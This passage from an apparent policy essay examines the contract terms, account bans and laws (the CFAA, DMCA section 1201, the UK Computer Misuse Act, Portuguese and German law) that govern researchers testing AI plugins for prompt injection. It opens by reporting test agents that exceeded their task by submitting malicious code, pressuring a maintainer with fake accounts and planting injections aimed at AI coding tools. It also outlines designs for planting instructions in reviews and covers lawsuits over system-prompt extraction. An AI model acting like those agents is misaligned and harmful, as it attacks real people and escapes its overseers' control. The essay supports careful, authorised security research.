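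In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. According to Scientific American, the maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence that anyone was harmed. The agents also sent malicious files to real people and planted hidden instructions meant to manipulate AI coding tools. They thus carried out indirect prompt injection in public, which Kaya and colleagues and Zhang and colleagues had designed their tests to avoid.

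AISI contained the incident within about an hour of discovering it through general network monitoring on 28 July. But the activity had begun on 25 July, according to a passage from AISI's technical paper that Willison (2026) quotes, so it may have gone unnoticed for up to three days.

Testers can also make mistakes with the obvious precaution of cutting off internet access. Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude was told during an outside partner's evaluation that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the live internet.

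AISI's agents had an offensive task and no filters, so their rate of ten bad runs in 122 would probably not apply to a plugin test. But even at one bad run in a thousand, the 7,200-run design described earlier would produce about seven incidents. Testers can reduce the danger by letting the agent write attack texts inside a sealed copy of the set-up while a fixed program sends the approved ones to the plugin. They can also block every network address the test doesn't need, which should be practical because a test of one plugin usually needs only a few.

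## Which contract terms restrict testing, and whose permission is needed?

Even a carefully contained test usually starts with opening an account, which means accepting a contract. The terms that apply depend on what the researcher does. An ordinary ChatGPT user accepts OpenAI's *Terms of Use* (2026), in effect since 1 January 2026, and its *Usage policies* (2026), a list of forbidden uses whose current version took effect on 20 November. If the user turns on an app, OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, also apply. A researcher who builds a test app also becomes a developer under OpenAI's *App Developer Terms* (2025), dated 17 December 2025.

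Anthropic has similar terms. Its *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) have applied to individual users of Claude since 8 October 2025. Its *Usage Policy* applies to anyone who sends its models text, including the "end users of products or services integrating Claude". A visitor who types into a shop's chatbot might therefore come under the policy without knowing that Anthropic is involved. The current version of the policy has an effective date of 12 November 2026, according to *Anthropic API Usage Policy*, a page by ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to such documents.

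### Which clause affects which step

The table sorts the main clauses by the part of a plugin test that they affect.

| Test step | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Getting past a safeguard | Terms of use: no attempt to "bypass any protective measures or safety mitigations" | Usage policy: no "jailbreaking or prompt injection" without Anthropic's prior authorisation |
| Probing for flaws | Usage policies: no "unsolicited safety testing" | Usage policy: no search for vulnerabilities "without authorization of the system owner" |
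| Reverse engineering | Terms of use: no attempt to discover "source code or underlying components" | Consumer terms: no attempt to "decompile, reverse engineer, disassemble" |
| Automating the runs | Terms of use: users may not "automatically or programmatically extract data or Output" | Consumer terms: no access by "automated or non-human means" without an API key or explicit permission |
| Straining the service | Terms of use: users may not "interfere with or disrupt our Services" | Consumer terms: users may not "abuse, harm, interfere with, or disrupt our Services" |
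| Breaking another company's terms | Terms of use: no use that "violates anyone's rights" | Usage policy: no conduct that circumvents the "terms of other platforms or services" |
| Publishing results | Service terms: an app's content "may be subject to the terms of the Application" | Consumer terms: no use that exposes anyone to "detriment of any type, including reputational harms" |

OpenAI's policy bans "unsolicited safety testing" but doesn't define it. The phrase could mean testing OpenAI's own safeguards or using ChatGPT to test somebody else's product, and a plugin test may well do both. The word "unsolicited" presumably means that tests OpenAI has invited, for example through a bug bounty, are allowed. The ban is probably not new, because OpenAI's *November 2026 Usage Policies update* (2026) summarises that month's changes and doesn't list it.

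OpenAI also allows "model evaluation and benchmarking" in the same policy, but only "within these boundaries", and the sentence is part of the rules against using OpenAI's models to train rival ones. A careful researcher wouldn't treat it as permission to attack anything, even though the phrase could seem to cover measuring how often a model obeys a poisoned tool.

Anthropic's exception for research is clearer but narrow. The part of its usage policy on computer systems allows security research on systems that the researcher owns, with the system owner's authorisation, or within the scope of a bug bounty or vulnerability disclosure policy. The exception applies only to that part. A different part bans prompt injection without Anthropic's prior authorisation. So if a travel company invited a researcher to attack its plugin inside Claude, the invitation would satisfy the rule on computer systems,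 but the researcher would still need Anthropic's authorisation to use prompt injection.

The scope of the prompt-injection ban is also unclear. Anthropic forbids bypassing its guardrails by "instructing the model to produce harmful outputs", and gives prompt injection as an example. The planted review in the earlier test design is meant to make the assistant save a hotel to a shortlist, which is hardly a harmful output. A researcher could argue that the clause doesn't cover such a mild test, but relying on that argument would be risky because the clause explicitly mentions prompt injection.

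### Automation and test apps

The limits on automation may be the most awkward restriction. At two minutes each, the 7,200 runs in the earlier design would take 240 hours of typing. An automated browser would avoid the typing, and Ogundoyin and colleagues used one on custom GPTs, but OpenAI's current consumer terms appear to prohibit it. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use* contain the same restriction.

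Customers who pay to use the models through an API, the interface for other programs, have more freedom. Anthropic exempts access by API key from its ban on automation. A June 2025 version of OpenAI's agreement for business and API customers prohibited extracting data "other than as permitted through the Services" and kept the ban on bypassing protective measures. ConductAtlas reproduces the short list of use restrictions in Anthropic's *Commercial Terms*, which bars customers from building competing products, reverse engineering or duplicating the service, or helping others do any of these things. Anthropic's usage policy also applies.

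An API key works well for measuring obedience rates but less well for testing the assistant that customers use, because it gives access to the model without the app around it. Huang and colleagues' comparison of clients suggests that API results may not carry over to the app.

OpenAI's developer terms also restrict researchers who build their own hostile test apps. The terms take effect when a developer first creates an app, and they cover connectors made in ChatGPT's developer mode as well as published apps. An app must not "pose a security vulnerability or threat to Users, us, or any third party". Wang and colleagues' malicious attractions app ran only in their own accounts, so it arguably threatened nobody, but OpenAI makes no exception for private experiments. Developers also promise not to hide what an app does when they submit it for publication, which rules out the test of the review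 process that Iqbal and colleagues considered and rejected.

Some of Anthropic's rules for its plugin directory prohibit the kinds of behavior an attack taxonomy would list. In the August 2026 wording, they ban "hidden, obfuscated, or encoded instructions", descriptions that don't match what a tool does, interference with calls to other plugins, and instructions that the plugin fetches from outside for Claude to carry out. These sensible rules would stop an honest vendor from claiming a rival's requests, as Expedia's description did in 2023, but they would also stop a researcher from listing a poisoned plugin to see what happens.

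### Can a researcher publish the results?

None of the clauses in the table bans publication outright. The closest is Anthropic's clause on "reputational harms", which covers uses of the service that Anthropic "reasonably believes" expose it, its users or a third party to harm. A paper reporting that Claude follows malicious instructions in hotel reviews could embarrass both Anthropic and the travel company, but writing a paper hardly seems to count as using Claude. Anthropic could probably use the clause more easily to close an account than to suppress a finding.

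With OpenAI, the harder question is who owns a plugin's answers, which a paper on the plugin needs to quote. OpenAI tells users that content from an app belongs neither to them nor to OpenAI and may come under the app's own terms. But under OpenAI's developer terms, the vendor of a published app grants its users a licence to copy, display and distribute the app's responses. A researcher could rely on that licence, though a vendor with stricter terms could dispute it. A similar licence covers any of a custom GPT builder's private text that appears in the output. It might help a researcher quote leaked instructions, but it wouldn't excuse how the researcher got them.

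### One test and five permissions

Suppose the imaginary travel plugin runs in ChatGPT and fetches hotel reviews from an independent review site. Hotels pay the travel company to list them. A researcher wants to post a hotel review containing an instruction, ask ChatGPT about that hotel, and see whether the plugin saves the hotel to a shortlist.

| Party | Part in the test | Who could give permission | What that permission leaves uncovered |
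|---|---|---|---|
| Platform (OpenAI) | ChatGPT relays the messages, and the test tries to get past its safeguards | OpenAI | The travel company's server and the review site |
| Model provider (also OpenAI here) | The model reads the planted instruction | OpenAI, or another company in the case of many website chatbots | The product built around the model |
| Plugin vendor (the travel company) | Its server fetches the review and saves the hotel | The travel company | ChatGPT's safeguards and the review site |
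| Vendor's customer (the hotel) | Its listing carries the planted review | The hotel, or the travel company if its contracts with hotels allow tests | Any other hotel |
| Owner of the outside content (the review site) | It stores and displays the review | The review site | The plugin, the model and the hotel |

The table has no row for the site's other visitors, because nobody could ask them all for permission. These visitors become part of the test if their assistants read the planted review, so the researcher has to design the test to protect them, for instance by using a page that only the test will fetch.

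OpenAI's permission alone would not be enough to test the travel company's plugin. Under OpenAI's developer terms, vendors agree that OpenAI may "review or test an App", but that clause does not mention outside researchers. Vendors also agree to let OpenAI's "employees and contractors" use the app, so OpenAI could perhaps hire a researcher and run the test in its own name. Someone who only sends reports to its bug bounty is unlikely to count as a contractor.

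Anthropic's directory terms are more explicit about security. In the June 2026 wording, vendors authorise Anthropic to test their software "for security vulnerabilities" at any time. They must also keep a channel open for vulnerability reports "from Anthropic and from third parties", and investigate them with reasonable care. Anthropic evidently expects outsiders to find flaws, but a vendor's agreement to accept their reports doesn't give them permission to test its software. The terms also rule out any "agency relationship" between Anthropic and the vendor, so a researcher can't treat consent from one as consent from the other.

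Vendors also have to give Anthropic a standard test account with sample data. An outside researcher needs something very similar to keep the test away from real bookings and customers. But the vendor supplies this account so that Anthropic can check the plugin, and a researcher would have to ask the vendor for one separately.

The travel company can't waive OpenAI's ban on bypassing safeguards either, and it probably can't give permission on the review site's behalf. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Says Developers Can Submit Apps to ChatGPT* (2025) quotes OpenAI as saying that apps in ChatGPT must "adhere to third-party terms of service when accessing their content". The travel company is therefore bound by the review site's terms itself, and its right to fetch reviews doesn't include a right to let someone post hostile ones.

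Breaking one company's terms can also breach another's. If the researcher used Claude to write and post the review, against the review site's rules, Anthropic could treat this as circumventing another service's terms. Its usage policy also lists "fake reviews" as a forbidden deceptive activity. Both rules could apply even though the plugin being tested belongs to ChatGPT. A scan like Padilla's, which went straight to strangers' MCP servers, needs permission only from the servers' operators, unless the researcher uses an assistant to write or run it. In that case, the assistant platform's terms also apply.

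### Designing the test to need fewer permissions

Changing the test can remove the need for some of the permissions in the table. With the travel company's help, the researcher could create a listing for an invented hotel, so no real hotel would have to give permission. If the travel company collected its own reviews, it could also give permission to use the system that stores them.

Replacing the instruction with a canary, a harmless and meaningless marker, would reduce the conflict with OpenAI's terms because the marker doesn't try to bypass any safeguard. The researcher would only be asking an ordinary question about a hotel and reading the answer, as vendors expect plugin users to do. OpenAI could still call this unsolicited safety testing, but its case would be weaker. However, a canary shows only whether planted text reaches the model, so testing whether ChatGPT follows a planted instruction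 would still need OpenAI's permission.

Even a reduced set of permission requests is slow to complete when a study covers many plugins. Testing 20 plugins on one platform requires agreement from the platform and 20 vendors. If each plugin also draws on a different outside site, the total rises to 41. The vendors who agree may well be those with the best security, so the results would probably overstate how secure the plugins are as a group. A researcher who skips the requests gets a more representative sample but risks losing their account.

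### Losing the account

Apart from any liability for breach of contract, a platform can punish a breach by closing the user's account, without going to court. Anthropic reserves the right to warn users, or to slow, limit, suspend or terminate their access, if it suspects that they "may have violated" its usage policy. OpenAI may suspend an account if it determines that the user broke its terms or, without having to identify a broken rule, that the use "could cause risk or harm" to OpenAI, its users or anyone else. Both companies accept appeals.

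A ban can disrupt more than the test that caused it, because every other project in the researcher's lab may depend on the same account. Anthropic also forbids people to get around a ban by opening a new account or using someone else's.

Some AI developers have suspended researchers' accounts during public-interest research. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) reviewed the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. It reports such suspensions at OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney, most often at Midjourney. It withholds most of the details to protect the researchers' anonymity, but it describes one case, in which Midjourney repeatedly suspended an artist's account without warning or explanation. The artist was investigating whether the company's image generator reproduced copyrighted images.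 Lost subscription fees soon reach hundreds of dollars, and opening a new account is hard when the company has blocked the researcher's credit card and email address.

Longpre and colleagues also looked at how the seven developers handled enforcement. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification for a decision, and the researchers found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. These findings date from March 2024, and they don't show how common suspensions were because they rest on cases the researchers happened to know about.

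The suspensions and the uncertainty affected what people chose to study. Llama, Meta's family of downloadable models, was popular with testers partly because they could run it on their own machines and had no account to lose. Longpre et al. also heard from colleagues that researchers might avoid trouble by studying milder subjects, such as attacks that only produce text, instead of the misuse of tools. If so, the terms discouraged the kind of research that plugins need most. This evidence is informal, and it may understate the effect, because everyone they talked to had decided to do safety research anyway, which left out anyone the terms had put off completely.

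OpenAI and Anthropic have both revised their rules since then. In 2024, Longpre and colleagues quoted Anthropic's usage policy as disallowing "adversarial testing". The policy now names jailbreaking and prompt injection instead, which Anthropic says it can authorise in advance. Anthropic's consumer terms also now direct users to information on appealing a suspension. OpenAI extended its protection for researchers in response to an early draft of the 2024 paper, but its usage policies now contain the ban on unsolicited safety testing. OpenAI may also grant partners exceptions case by case, each covering only the approved partner and use. The one example it gives concerns national security and law enforcement, so it is hard to tell whether a university lab would get an exception to test plugins.

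Appeals against account bans rarely succeed. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts between July and December 2025, received about 52,000 appeals, and overturned about 1,700 bans, or roughly 3% of those appealed (*System Trust and Reporting*, 2026). A researcher with a good explanation might have better odds, since many of the failed appeals may have come from people whose bans were justified, but the figures don't separate researchers from other users.

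Many researchers who break OpenAI's terms never hear from the company, and Longpre and colleagues described its enforcement as often lax. Researchers can't rely on this tolerance as they could on permission, because OpenAI keeps the right to enforce a rule even after letting earlier breaches pass. A lab could lose its account for the same kind of test it had already been running for two years.

### The case for the terms

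The companies have decent reasons for writing rules this broad. Testers send the same hostile prompts from the same kinds of accounts as attackers, and an attacker who is caught can claim to be doing research. Anthropic's figures work out to nearly 8,000 bans a day, which leaves little time to ask each user about motives. Longpre and colleagues accept that telling the two groups apart is the main difficulty but think it is manageable, and they propose that companies protect good-faith researchers who follow disclosure rules. They also point out that the present terms deter honest researchers more than attackers. Researchers with careers to protect may decide not to test because of a usage policy that data thieves will ignore, so the thieves may find the flaw first.

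Tests can also hurt people who never agreed to them, and the AISI incident shows that even a well-resourced government body can lose control of one. This is a strong argument for restricting live tests, but a much weaker one for restricting experiments like Wang and colleagues', where both the attacker and the victim belonged to the researchers. The same clauses cover both kinds of test.

Researchers also need the vendor's permission. Under the current contracts, OpenAI can't authorize attacks on a travel company's server, so a general permission from OpenAI might mislead researchers into thinking they were safe. But the platforms write the contracts that vendors must accept to get listed, and have already used them to secure testing rights for themselves. They could use the same contracts to secure testing rights for researchers.

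For now, users have little help in judging plugins. OpenAI describes third-party apps as "not developed or verified by OpenAI" and warns people, in capital letters, to enable an app only if they know and trust the underlying service and have read its terms. Anthropic labels some plugins in its directory as verified but adds that "Verification isn't a security audit". An ordinary customer has no practical way to find out whether a travel plugin passes hostile reviews to the model. Independent researchers could, but they would usually need permission from several companies first.

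## What legal risk does a researcher run by breaking the terms?

A researcher who tests a plugin without permission could face three legal claims: breach of contract, unauthorised access to a computer, and circumvention. For breach of contract, the company can ask a court for money or for an order to stop the testing. Unauthorised access is a crime in most countries, so it can lead to prosecution, and in the United States the victim can also sue. Circumvention, under copyright law, means getting past a digital lock that protects a copyrighted work.

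The same few messages to a chatbot can lead to claims for breach of contract, computer fraud and circumvention. OpenEvidence, which runs an AI chatbot for doctors, sued a competitor called Pathway Medical in February 2025 for allegedly trying to extract the chatbot's system prompt. OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) includes all three claims, as well as trade-secret theft and unfair competition. Showing that someone broke the terms of service proves much of a breach-of-contract claim, but it doesn't prove computer fraud or circumvention.

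### Breach of contract

A company that sues has to show that the researcher accepted the terms and broke them, and it also has to show a loss to win much money. A typical plugin test costs the company very little, so losing the account would often hurt the researcher more than paying damages. Someone who sends requests straight to a vendor's server, without opening an account, may never have accepted any terms.

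A company that builds its business on breaking the terms can owe larger sums. hiQ Labs collected data from public LinkedIn profiles and sold analyses of it to employers. It agreed to a $500,000 judgment in December 2022, after a judge ruled that it had broken LinkedIn's user agreement.

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a non-profit research group, did better when X Corp., which owns the social network X, sued it over critical reports that used data allegedly collected in breach of X's terms. A federal judge dismissed the suit in March 2024 (Knight Institute, *Order (granting CCDH's Motion to Dismiss)*, 2024). X wanted compensation for losing advertisers after the reports, and the judge held that it couldn't use a contract claim to recover losses caused by speech. The same reasoning should help a researcher whose paper embarrasses a travel company, but it wouldn't help one whose test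 crashed the company's server.

### The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act

The main US hacking law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA). *Legal Risks of Adversarial Machine Learning Research* (Siva Kumar, Penney and colleagues, 2020) identifies the two provisions that matter most for attacks on AI. One forbids intentionally accessing a computer "without authorization", or exceeding authorised access, and thereby obtaining information. The other forbids knowingly sending a program, information, code or command and thereby intentionally causing damage. Damage includes any impairment to the integrity or availability of data, and the law covers almost any computer on the internet.

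Both are crimes, and a victim can also sue. A company that sues over access usually has to meet what ZwillGen's *Web Scraping Digest* (2026) calls the $5,000 "loss" requirement. This is easy to meet because the company can count what it spent investigating and responding. OpenEvidence based its claim partly on the cost of countering further attacks.

Before 2021, US appeals courts disagreed about whether breaking terms of service could count as exceeding authorised access. Siva Kumar and colleagues counted four that took the broad view, including those covering Massachusetts and Texas. Three others, including those covering New York and California, held that a user exceeded authorised access only by getting past a technical barrier.

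The Supreme Court read the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act narrowly in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). A police sergeant in Georgia had looked up a licence plate for money in a police database that he was allowed to use, but not for that purpose. The Court held that he had not violated the Act, because a person exceeds authorised access only by entering areas of a computer that are off-limits to them, such as particular files or databases. Using permitted information for an improper purpose isn't enough, as Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) explains. The Court compared access to a gate that is either up or down, but in a footnote it left open whether a contract or policy could lower the gate without a technical barrier.

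Two other decisions suggest that breaking ordinary terms of service usually doesn't violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. In *Sandvig v. Barr* (2020), academics wanted to create fictitious profiles on hiring websites to test them for discrimination, which the sites' terms prohibited. A federal judge in Washington, DC, held that this wouldn't be a crime under the Act. The facts are close to a plugin researcher's situation, but other judges don't have to follow a trial court's ruling. In *hiQ v. LinkedIn* (2022), the Ninth Circuit, the appeals court for California and other western states, concluded that scraping public web pages probably isn't access without authorisation, since anyone may open them. hiQ still lost on the contract claim that same year.

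A company can still revoke a particular person's access. In *Facebook v. Power Ventures* (2016), the Ninth Circuit held that Power Ventures acted without authorisation when it kept accessing Facebook after receiving a cease-and-desist letter, even though Facebook users had consented. Mondaq describes this as the operator's authority to revoke access "regardless of user consent". A researcher who opens a new account after a ban, or continues after a lawyer's letter, therefore runs a much greater legal risk than one who has only broken the terms.

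The Justice Department reduced the criminal risk in May 2022, when it told federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research. The policy covers people who access a computer solely to test for, investigate or correct a security flaw, who do so in a way designed to avoid harm, and who use the results mainly to make that kind of product or its users safer. It also generally rules out charges based only on a breach of a public website's terms.

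But the policy binds only federal prosecutors. A travel company can still sue, a state can still prosecute under its own computer crime law, and the department can change the policy without asking Congress. The definition also concerns security, so it fits a test of whether a plugin leaks bookings better than a test of whether its hotel recommendations are biased.

### Is prompt injection unauthorised access?

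Siva Kumar and colleagues considered evasion attacks, in which someone alters an input so that an AI system gives the wrong answer. They thought neither provision was likely to apply, because the system accepts the query and the attacker doesn't get past a barrier or damage any data. They reached the same conclusion under the broad reading of the Act, because the terms of service in their example didn't prohibit such queries.

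Siva Kumar and colleagues' argument applies only partly to plugins. They had in mind systems such as image classifiers, which only return an answer, whereas an assistant with plugins can read a mailbox or change a booking. Terms of service have also changed, and Anthropic's policy now explicitly prohibits prompt injection. Breaking such a rule could well have violated the Act under the broad reading, but this matters less since *Van Buren*, in which the Court took the narrow approach that Siva Kumar and colleagues had predicted.

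What the attacker obtains probably matters more than the technique. A visitor who gets a shop's chatbot to write a poem hasn't entered any closed part of the system. Extracting a hidden system prompt is harder to classify. The shop can argue that visitors had no right to see the prompt, and the visitor can reply that the chatbot was open to the public and the only barrier was an instruction to the model not to reveal it. *Van Buren* doesn't settle whether such an instruction counts as a gate.

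Hijacking a stranger's assistant to forward their email looks much more like ordinary hacking, because the attacker obtains information from an account closed to outsiders. I doubt a court would care much that the attacker used a paragraph of English instead of a stolen password. If the hidden text made the assistant delete messages, the provision on damage could apply too. Siva Kumar and colleagues list code that deletes emails among the established examples. A researcher who uses invented data in their own accounts avoids most of this risk.

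*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023) reports on a July 2022 workshop where most participants saw no need to amend anti-hacking laws specifically for attacks on AI. The report also notes deep uncertainty about what counts as a vulnerability in an AI system. For example, someone wearing sunglasses may confuse a facial recognition system without attacking it. The workshop took place eight months before ChatGPT had plugins, so it is weak evidence about assistants that act with a user's credentials. Existing law seems adequate for hijacked mailboxes, but judges would have to decide how it applies to hidden prompts.

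### Three lawsuits without a verdict

OpenEvidence's lawsuits could have let judges decide the question. The company alleged that Pathway's chief medical officer had registered with another person's professional identifier and then used prompt injection to seek protected information. It compared benchmarking to buying a rival's soda and tasting it, but said prompt injection was more like sneaking onto the rival's premises to get the recipe.

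Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) argues that the CFAA doesn't apply to public websites and that Pathway obtained nothing. It describes a single 15-minute chat in which the chatbot kept replying that the question was outside its scope. It also says that the officer, a Canadian doctor, had no US identifier to enter and otherwise used his real name and email address.

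The argument that Pathway obtained nothing matters for researchers because the access provision requires the person to obtain information. A company may therefore have little basis to sue under that provision over a failed extraction, although the Act also makes attempts a crime. The case is a poor guide to honest research because the officer allegedly used a false identifier, so a win for OpenEvidence might have rested on how he gained access rather than on what he typed.

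OpenEvidence dropped the Pathway suit in October 2025 but kept the right to bring the claims again (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition*, 2025). Doximity, a defendant in a parallel case, had by then bought Pathway. A week later, OpenEvidence told another court that it had settled with a third competitor, Veracity Health (Bloomberg Law, *OpenEvidence Settles AI Prompt-Hack Suit Against Veracity Health*, 2025). *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection* had described the remaining case, against Doximity, as a possible precedent on whether prompting a model can be computer fraud. Hughes reported on 20 October 2026 that the two companies had settled (*OpenEvidence, Doximity settle thorny AI legal battle*). All three suits therefore ended without a verdict on that question, and settlements don't set precedents.

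A defendant can face demands for internal material before any verdict. In its complaint, OpenEvidence asked the court to order Pathway to hand over its source code and internal messages for inspection. OpenEvidence sued even though Pathway had already told it that the prompts were benign and sent in good faith.

### Can the user's consent replace the service's?

A tester who uses an AI assistant might argue that users are entitled to have it access anything their own accounts can access. *Amazon v. Perplexity* raises a similar question. Perplexity's Comet web browser has an AI assistant that can shop on Amazon when the user asks it to. Amazon sued Perplexity under the CFAA and a similar California law.

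In March 2026, a trial judge granted Amazon a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that applies while a case continues, against Perplexity over its AI assistant. According to Cooley's *Court Finds AI Agent May Violate State Federal Law* (2026), the ruling suggested that a user's consent may not be enough to authorize access once the website's operator has expressly revoked permission. On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. It reasoned that the assistant "is a tool, not a person for statutory purposes", so the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon (McCarthy, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, 2026).

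On 10 September the court rejected another attempt by Amazon to block the assistant, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case is now back in the trial court.

The Ninth Circuit found that Perplexity did not access Amazon's computers, so, as ZwillGen points out, it had no need to decide whether Perplexity had authorisation. It did not rule that a user's consent can replace Amazon's. The decision offers little comfort to a plugin researcher, who is in the user's position. The court also said that Amazon can still regulate its users through private terms of service, and Eric Goldman, commenting on McCarthy's post, asks whether Amazon could now bring its claims against the users instead. The judges did worry about exposing ordinary people to criminal liability for using agents, which suggests they would be reluctant to read the Act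 as making that use a crime.

The ruling may also not apply to ChatGPT. Comet runs on the user's computer, whereas OpenAI's servers relay a plugin request to the vendor. ZwillGen expects such technical differences to matter, and the court left open a different outcome where a developer has more control over its agent. A court might then treat OpenAI as the party that accessed the travel company's server, but the researcher would still have written the request that started the attack.

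If a researcher gives an AI agent a testing task and the agent attacks a target that nobody approved, as happened to AISI, the court's reasoning suggests that the researcher would be responsible as the person who used the tool. The CFAA punishes only intentional access, so a real accident might not violate it, but the court expressly left open claims for ordinary negligence and other civil wrongs.

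### Digital locks

Section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA) prohibits circumventing a technical measure that effectively controls access to a copyrighted work. A system prompt, a plugin's code or a private file might be such a work. Section 1201 mainly concerns tests that extract something, because persuading an assistant to save a hotel to a shortlist doesn't give anyone access to a copyrighted work.

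Two recent rulings help show what counts as an access control under section 1201. In December 2025, a judge in New York held that OpenAI had not circumvented anything by ignoring robots.txt, a file that website owners use to ask automated visitors to stay away. Sookman (2025), in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling*, calls this a first in AI copyright litigation. By contrast, Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026) describes a ruling that treated SearchGuard as an access control. SearchGuard blocks automated collection of Google's search results, rather than only requesting that visitors refrain from it.

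A plugin can have both kinds of barrier. Its login page and any filter that stops suspicious messages resemble SearchGuard. An instruction telling the model not to reveal its system prompt is closer to robots.txt, because it works only if the model complies, although a well-trained model will comply much more reliably than a hostile web crawler. OpenEvidence pleaded that the defences and refusals built into its platform were access controls, and Pathway disputed that it had circumvented any.

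The damages could, in theory, be large. A successful plaintiff can choose statutory damages of $200 to $2,500 for each act of circumvention, without having to prove a loss. If a court treated each extraction as a separate act, a researcher who extracted 200 system prompts could owe between $40,000 and $500,000.

Every three years, the US Copyright Office considers exemptions from section 1201 of the Digital Millennium Copyright Act. One existing exemption covers good-faith security research, but it requires the owner's or operator's authorisation for work on someone else's computer system, so it does little for a researcher who wants to test a vendor's server without permission. In October 2024 the Office recommended against a separate exemption for research into bias and other problems in generative AI, and the Librarian of Congress, who makes the final decision, agreed. The Office found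 that the researchers' difficulties came mostly from terms of service and account restrictions rather than from section 1201.

I think the Office was largely right about the cause. An exemption would have removed a legal claim that rarely comes up, and companies could still have closed researchers' accounts. But without an exemption, a researcher who has to bypass an actual technical lock lacks clear protection. The next regular round of exemptions should take effect in October 2027.

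### Britain, Portugal and Germany

Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it an offence to cause a computer to perform any function with intent to gain access to a program or data, if the person knows that the access is unauthorised. The maximum sentence is two years in prison. Because the offence covers causing a computer to act, a British tester would benefit less from arguing that the assistant, or its maker, accessed the vendor's server.

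Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, access is unauthorised if the person lacks consent from somebody entitled to control it. Terms of service therefore matter more directly than they do under *Van Buren*, because a company can use them to define what it consents to. The Act also has no defence for good-faith research. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at creating one for researchers who find and report vulnerabilities. His statement doesn't protect anybody from prosecution, so a British researcher still needs permission for anything that looks like an intrusion.

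Portugal went further in December 2025, when a decree-law added an exemption to its cybercrime law for people who look for vulnerabilities in the public interest. They must report what they find at once to the system's owner and the national cybersecurity centre, do no more than is necessary to find the flaw, keep any data confidential and delete it within ten days of the repair. They may not seek a financial advantage beyond their normal pay. The exemption excludes methods such as overloading a service, stealing passwords, installing malware and social engineering (tricking people into giving up access).

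Parts of a plugin test would fit the exemption well. A researcher could plant a harmless marker, see that it reaches the model, and report the finding. It is less certain whether an attack that tricks a model counts as social engineering. The term usually means deceiving a person, but a court might see little difference if the model then used a person's account. The exemption concerns criminal liability, so the vendor or platform could still close the researcher's account or sue for breach of contract.

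Germany, which is sometimes mentioned alongside Portugal, only drafted a reform in 2024. The justice ministry proposed that access should not count as unauthorised if a researcher intended to find a flaw and report it to someone who could fix it, and the access was necessary to do so. The governing coalition collapsed within days, and the bill did not pass before the election. That same year, a court fined a programmer €3,000 in the kind of case the reform was meant to prevent. While investigating a fault in a retail company's software, he had found a database password stored in the program, used it to look at data belonging to many other customers, and reported the problem.

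### US state AI laws

American states have also been passing laws on advanced AI. *What Ten State AI Bills Mean for Security Research* (Disclose.io, 2026) reviews ten bills from seven states. Four had become law, in California, Illinois, New York and Connecticut. These laws impose duties on large AI developers, such as publishing safety frameworks and reporting incidents, but none creates an offence or a safe harbour for researchers.

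Disclose.io, a project that promotes legal protection for security researchers, expects the bills to affect researchers indirectly, by giving developers that have to reduce the risk of AI-assisted cyberattacks another reason to make their models refuse ambiguous security requests. An assistant may therefore refuse to help a researcher write test attacks even if the vendor has given written permission. Disclose.io presents this as an inference and acknowledges that the labs were already refusing such requests. The catastrophes the bills cover are also far removed from a plugin test. The California law and those modelled on it, for example, set the threshold at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage.

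Connecticut's definition of a cyberattack is better for researchers because it covers only access that is unauthorised or exceeds authorisation. An authorised test is therefore not a cyberattack under that law, although a developer can still block it.

### Three tests under US law

The table applies the three kinds of claim to tests like those in earlier sections. It gives a rough assessment under US law, and the details of a test could change any entry.

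| Test | Breach of contract | Unauthorised access | Circumvention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hostile app in the researcher's own platform account | Likely | Weak claim | Weak claim |
| Canary read through the researcher's own account | Arguable | Very weak claim | No obvious claim |
| Probe of a stranger's server | Depends on whether the researcher accepted terms | Weak to strong, depending on what the probe reaches | Possible if it extracts protected material |

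The experiment by Wang and colleagues falls in the first row. They tested only their own two apps, so they obtained no other customer's data. The realistic risk was losing their accounts. OpenAI could complain that they used undocumented options, but raising a message's priority is quite different from entering a closed database. Every user's browser receives the code that revealed those options, so it would be hard to argue that they had bypassed an access restriction.

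A canary is even safer if the researcher plants it in a place they own. Planting it in a fake review on a real travel site would also breach that site's terms and might prompt a complaint from the hotel.

Probing a stranger's server carries the most risk, though less if the server has no login page. Connecting to an open MCP server and reading its public list of tools looks defensible under the reasoning in *hiQ*. Making the server return hidden database rows or using it to reach an internal address is harder to defend, because the operator can argue that access to them was restricted. Padilla's scan included both of these tests. Its precautions and private reports would help under the Justice Department's policy, but the operators could still sue.

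## What permission can a researcher get today?

A researcher who wants to test a plugin without breaking a contract can get permission in a few ways. The table gives the usual position for each, though individual programmes differ.

| Route | Who grants it | What it covers | What the researcher may publish | Does it reach another company's plugin? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Platform's bug bounty | The platform | Flaws in the platform's own products | Usually nothing until the platform agrees | Only if the vendor's terms also allow the test |
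| Written consent | The plugin vendor | The vendor's server and test accounts | Whatever the two sides agree | Yes, but not the platform's safeguards |
| Researcher access programme | The model provider | Free use of a model | Usually up to the researcher | No |
| Security verification | The model provider | Help that the model would otherwise refuse | No effect | No |
| Embedded evaluation | The AI developer | Its models and internal practices | A report, with limited redactions | No |

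### What the large bounties cover

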